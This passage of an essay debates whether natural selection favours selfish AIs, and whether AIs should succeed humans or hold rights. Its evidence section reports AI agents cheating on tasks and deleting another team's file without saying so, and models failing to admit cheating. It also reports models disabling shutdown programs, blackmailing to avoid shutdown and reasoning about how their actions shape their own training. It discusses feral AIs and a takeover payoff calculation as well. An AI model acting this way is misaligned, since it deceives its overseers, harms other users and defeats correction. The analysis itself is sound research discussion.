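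Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards. He writes that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio "is greater than relatedness", but the rule requires that ratio, c/b, to be smaller than *r*. Taken literally, his version would make self-sacrifice evolve most easily between strangers. His conclusion still follows from the correct rule. If AIs' relatedness to humans is close to zero, selection will almost never favour AIs that help humans. He adds that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that AIs would favour one another. In slides from 2024, he summed up the expected character of advanced AIs as "egoistic+nepotistic".

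But he defines kinship by shared information, and language models carry some of ours because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. By his definition, they might count as kin.

Relatedness measures whether the recipient of help is more likely than an average member of the population to carry the inherited trait that makes the helper help. Strangers therefore count as unrelated, even though any two people share more than 99% of their DNA. Competing AI models learn from much the same human writing, so it gives none of them a special tie to us. An AI that protected people would not spread its protective tendency by doing so unless people copied the AI in return. It could also preserve human writing without preserving people. Training on human text may still make AIs kind at first, but whether they stay kind depends on how well kind systems compete with the rest.

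The same point weakens part of Hendrycks's case. His comparison with cows counts total overlap, which is the wrong measure. Two companies' models are not close kin merely because both are AIs. Copies of a single model are close kin, so selection could favour loyalty among them, but that would not unite AIs in general against humanity. Hendrycks's appendix allows for this, noting that an agent may do better to compete with others whose information differs from its own.

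Hendrycks also considers whether AIs might treat people well because they had reasoned their way to morality, as Forethought hopes. He says this would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs act on them. He doubts the second condition as much as the others. An AI that aimed to maximize the total pleasure of all sentient beings might decide that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with digital minds, a decision some successionists would presumably think was right.

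### Cowen's request for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built a formal model, as evolutionary biologists and economists often do. Cowen wanted a model that accounted for the fact that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to account for people's ability to reward AIs for good results, as employers do with staff, and to stop investing in those that shirk.

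Hendrycks's paper lists traits that could help an AI to spread, starting with being useful and then *appearing* useful. People who know less than an AI may end up rewarding it for telling them what they already believe. Payment by results has the same weakness, since people can pay only for the results they see. Hendrycks also argues that exchange protects humans only while they have something to offer. These arguments are verbal, so they cannot establish how strong each effect would be.

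Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have since built a model of this kind. In it, AIs can either help humans, which slows their own growth, or devote all their resources to copying themselves. Helping humanity in general gives an AI no advantage, because rivals that don't help share the benefits. Helping can be an advantage if AIs of one lineage are liable to fail together and people choose to restore the helpful ones.

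Suppose, using the numbers from the worked example, that a failure hits every tenth cycle. A selfish lineage grows about 5.2-fold over nine normal cycles, but if people then restore only a tenth of it, it ends at about half its original size. A helpful lineage that doesn't grow but that people restore in full ends up ahead. If the selfish AIs learn to restore half of their number themselves, however, they end at about 2.6 times their original size and overtake the helpful lineage.

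Lo and Zhao therefore partly support both Cowen and Hendrycks. In their model, selection can favour AIs that help people even if those AIs are not our kin, because the accuracy with which people reward helpful AIs plays much the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule. But the effect can vanish as AIs become able to manage without human help, or if people leave checking on AIs to others. Even where selection favours some help, it may not favour enough for humans to survive.

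### Wild animals or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet breeders produced meek and obedient dogs by killing those that attacked people or refusing to breed from them. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. They think AIs are still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. This doesn't make the systems safe, since an army could breed lethal AIs just as people have bred fighting dogs.

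Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in his appendix. He sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, because competition limits people's freedom to select the traits they want. A developer who chooses whatever sells is responding to market pressure. One who removes selfishness from an AI may lose to a competitor who leaves it in. Once a society depends on an AI, it may be too late to select against it. AIs may also hide selfish traits from people trying to remove them.

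Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the trait came from. They are right, but Hendrycks needs only a little selfishness at the start, from any source. Ordinary training could be that source, since Bengio describes how it can lead a model to preserve itself. Boudry and Friederich's reply about competition is better. Airlines and nuclear power companies compete, yet both industries have become much safer because of regulation and, for airlines, customers who care about crashes.

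Airline passengers risk their own lives, but a firm that uses an unconstrained agent takes the profit while other people may bear much of the harm. The firm's own preferences will therefore do less to keep the agent safe. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is also harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, because it has far more uses, and that engineers understand its workings much less well. They maintain that neither difference would make selection blind.

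They agree with Hendrycks that it would be gravely dangerous if AIs went "feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. But they think the analogy with farm animals is too comforting. Selecting cows for milk leaves them as easy to control as before, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, which is what has kept humans in charge.

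In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry answers that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example is weak because a chess program has no information about the world outside the board. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves without authorization.

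Boudry thinks that some AIs will probably go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting down the escaped ones. A successionist in Bengio's sense would have a motive to release an AI, and a single successionist could turn a domesticated system feral.

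## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

Anyone who released an AI to replace humanity would probably think they were correcting an injustice. Page told Musk that putting humans first was speciesism, and a person who believes this may see human control of AI as a kind of bigotry.

### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

The charge of speciesism comes from the debate about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*, where he argued that equal pains matter equally, whatever the creature's species. By the same reasoning, if an AI could suffer as a person does, the fact that it runs on silicon would be no reason to count its suffering for less.

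This gives such an AI a claim to equal consideration, which is much less than a claim to take over. Singer's principle also gives no weight to intelligence, since a clever person's toothache counts no more than anyone else's. So the principle doesn't help Sutton when he asks why the smartest should not become powerful. If intelligence did give a right to rule, clever people would be justified in ruling everyone else, and much of the treatment of animals that Singer condemned would be excusable.

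Hendrycks comes near this point when he says that people would not like AIs to treat them as people treat cows, but he means it as a warning about what is likely. His other views fit poorly with a defence of loyalty to the species, because he blames evolved favouritism towards kin for contributing to racism and wants strong social norms to overcome it. A successionist could ask why favouritism towards humans should be exempt. His best answer is that his case doesn't depend on favouring humans, because successors that cared only about spreading would be a loss by the successionists' own standards. Bengio's comment that the successionists' arguments give him the creeps expresses loyalty to the species but gives no reason for it.

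The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favoring our own species in an essay called *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans, and thought we should ask any human who agreed with them, "Which side are you on?" For Williams, people's concern for one another needs no justification from outside human life. A successionist will reply that a racist could ask the same question. Williams thought the cases differed, because racists feel they must invent some further fact about the people they despise, whereas "she's a human being" is already a reason to help someone. People's intuitions divide over whether it can still be a reason when the other party is a machine with a mind like ours, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

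A stronger argument for succession than AIs' intelligence is that they might have more at stake than humans. Faggella speaks of forms of bliss that humans cannot imagine. If an AI could get a thousand times as much happiness as a person from the same resources, equal consideration would seem to favour giving it everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared giving such minds all the world's resources with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% to humans. If happiness rises in proportion to resources, the second policy produces 99.99% as much happiness among the digital minds. If AI had made the economy vastly larger, 0.01% might still leave people well off. So even someone who cares only about total happiness would gain almost nothing by getting rid of humanity. But somebody would have to protect the human share once AIs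 held nearly all the power.

The other answer to the charge is that replacing people against their will would wrong them, even if their replacements were happier, because people alive today have plans, attachments and children. Singer himself wrote in *Practical Ethics* (1979) that self-conscious beings lead lives of their own and are not mere receptacles for happiness. Bengio has backed a political form of consent. In October 2025 he signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

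Successionists can reply that every generation gives way to the next without anyone asking the old for permission. The comparison is fair if people freely choose to have fewer children and humanity dwindles, but not if a takeover happens during the lifetime of people who object. The consent argument also has a difficulty, because it is unclear who would have to agree. If everyone had to, one person could block any change, but a bare majority could hardly consent to other people's deaths. Voters routinely hand power to governments that many of them opposed, and this is tolerable because they can take it back. The consent argument is therefore strongest against a handover that nobody could reverse.

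### What would the successors be like?

Much of this would matter less if AIs were sure to be honest and kind. The largest recent comparison of their behavior is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

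Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and the four models whose weights anyone can download ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7, from Musk's company, reached 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%), but far too narrow to explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%.

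Hendrycks's argument requires AIs to vary, and they clearly do. It also requires the worse-behaved ones to spread faster, which is a question about customers. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that natural selection needs no biology, makes clear what is missing. It gives the change in the average of any trait in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here *z* is a model's cheating rate, *w* is the factor by which its use grows, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the change in the cheating rate from one version to the next. The first term is positive if use grows faster for models that cheat more. The second term reflects changes developers make between versions. Gray Swan measures *z* but not *w*.

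Suppose three equally popular models cheat in 0.8%, 8.0% and 62.8% of runs, an average of 23.9%. If their use grows by factors of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 respectively, the average falls to 17.4%. If the growth factors are reversed, it rises to 29.8%. The same test results are therefore consistent with either a fall or a rise. If, in the second case, each model is also replaced by a version that cheats half as often, the average falls to 14.9%, even though use of the worst model grew the most.

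There are signs of that kind of improvement. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the comparison is loose because Flash models are built to be cheap and fast. Boudry and Friederich would expect this improvement from developers who act like dog breeders. Hendrycks could answer that the newer models may only have become better at recognizing tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them but does not stop a model from guessing that it is being tested. He could also point out that if buyers choose models for their low price, and the cheap models cheat more, cheating will spread even if no buyer wants it.

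UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a similar problem in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules expressly forbade, and no prompt encouraged this. An AI monitor read the full record of each run, and the institute treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tried to cheat in some runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. This is a problem for Cowen's hope that people can reward AIs for good results, because an owner who relies on an agent's own account may reward it for cheating.

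Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without any customer choosing it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

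Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of fitness, so this comes closer to supporting his argument than a ranking of models does. Agents also kept cheating after they moved to a new task. When Vaid gave agents a fresh problem and a blank record, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had previously seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those whose earlier record had also been blank. But this evidence only shows a trick spreading among agents working side by side. It doesn't show whether companies would then keep or copy those agents.

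The evidence on self-preservation is harder to interpret. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe what they noticed in records of routine tests at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned that its present actions might become training material and so shape later models. For instance, it considered that a bad action now could make similar ones more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training.

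A model that reasons this way could behave well during training to keep its goals, then pursue them afterward. In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3's reasoning seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. That might reassure someone who shares Sutton's view of AIs as offspring, as a parent would be pleased by a child who worried about forming bad habits, but the same reasoning would protect bad goals equally well. It would also let current AIs influence the next generation's values, which designers are supposed to choose. Højmark and Newman found the pattern in one model, and only some of the time.

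The best-known test of resistance to shutdown is a 2025 study by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. The models could edit the shutdown program. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled it to finish the problems, even when told not to interfere. In some conditions, a model did so in up to 97% of runs.

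The models may have resisted shutdown in order to survive, or only to finish their task. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, examined an early version of the test and found that the models they tried stopped resisting once they were told plainly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models had resisted because their instructions conflicted. The Palisade team later found that the wording of the prompt made a large difference, and that models resisted more when it implied that they would never run again, which is harder to explain as confusion about instructions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls another experiment, from 2025, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Those scenarios were invented and left the model few other options. None of these results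 shows a stable wish to live, but an AI that disables its off switch to finish a task is a problem for its operators whatever its reasons. All of the results also come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

Sutton has a good reply to all this evidence. He told Patel that language models imitate people and have no real goals, so he does not regard them as the successors he has in mind, which would learn from their own experience. But developers already train language models partly by reinforcement learning, the method he pioneered. Højmark and Newman suspect that GLM-5.3 picked up its habit during that training, as a by-product of seeking rewards. If they are right, AIs that learned entirely from rewards might show more of this behaviour.

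### Should AIs have rights, and when?

Bengio wants people to keep the ability to shut AIs down, which Sutton thinks no good parent would ask for. On the World Economic Forum podcast, Bengio said that people will almost certainly want to shut AIs down to replace them with better versions, and that an AI that understood this might try to escape. In December 2025 he told The Guardian that granting rights to AIs would be a mistake, since people might then have no right to switch them off. He compared it to giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials, according to Storyboard18, an Indian business news site, and said that leading models already show early signs of self-preservation in experiments. The shutdown tests support that claim as a description of behaviour, but much less as a claim about motive. His comparison also assumes that AIs would be hostile, which the two sides dispute.

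He made his argument more fully in *Illusions of AI Consciousness*, an article he wrote with Eric Elmoznino for the journal Science in September 2025. They left open whether AIs can be conscious, but expected that as AIs meet more of the conditions that scientific theories associate with consciousness, more people will believe they are conscious, whether or not it is true. They expected these people to want to give AIs the protections that conscious beings normally enjoy, including a right to go on existing. Bengio and Elmoznino pointed out that human laws assume citizens are mortal and separate from one another, whereas people can copy software and keep it indefinitely. They recommended building AIs that seem and function more like tools.

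This argument is strongest against a right to continued existence. A rule against making AIs suffer would still let people switch them off, much as laws against cruelty to animals allow a vet to put a dog down. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued in 2023 that people owe some moral consideration to any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, and that some AIs would probably pass that threshold by 2030. Someone could accept this and still agree with Bengio about the off switch.

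Hendrycks would withhold rights from AIs for several decades. He fears that AIs may take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, and that governments may respond by protecting them from deactivation. He accepts that people might someday share society with AIs equitably. Until then, he would avoid building AIs that can suffer or that deserve rights for any other reason. Without that condition, the delay would be much harder to defend, since it could mean decades of mistreating beings that can suffer. But he gives no test for whether an AI can suffer or deserves rights, and his own account of competition suggests that some company will build such an AI if customers like it.

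Faggella also wants to go slowly, because a hasty handover could end the consciousness he hopes to pass on. He and Hendrycks could support many of the same restrictions for years. But Faggella wants people to use that time to learn how to build a conscious successor, while Hendrycks wants them to avoid building conscious machines until people can safely live alongside them.

The strongest argument for earlier rights appeals to human safety. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that an AI with no rights has little to lose by attacking people. If its goals differ from its owners', it can expect them to switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to attack first. Its owners know this, which gives them a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages,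 so that both sides would benefit from peace.

Suppose an AI would gain 1,000 units by seizing control, and nothing if it tried and failed. If it expects people to switch it off anyway, it gains nothing from peace, so even a 1% chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If it can earn and keep 100 units through trade, the attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 10%. With a 50% chance of success, the AI would have to expect more than 500 units from trade for peace to be the better choice.

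So the proposal works best while AIs are fairly weak, which is when Hendrycks most wants to withhold rights. He expects trade to stop protecting people once AIs are far more capable, and notes that humans seldom cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Economists would answer that even a much less productive partner can be worth trading with, because it frees the stronger one for more valuable work. That is true, but people might not earn enough from this trade to live on. An AI that could own property could also use its earnings to buy computers and run more copies of itself, which would give people less control over which AIs spread.

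Public support for AI rights depends on the question. In a poll by the Sentience Institute, which supports moral rights for all sentient beings, nearly four in ten American adults backed legal rights for a sentient AI, while most people in the Blue Rose poll opposed legal rights for AI. The word "sentient" may explain part of the difference. If it does, support could grow quickly as more people come to believe that the systems they talk to have feelings, which Bengio and Elmoznino expect.
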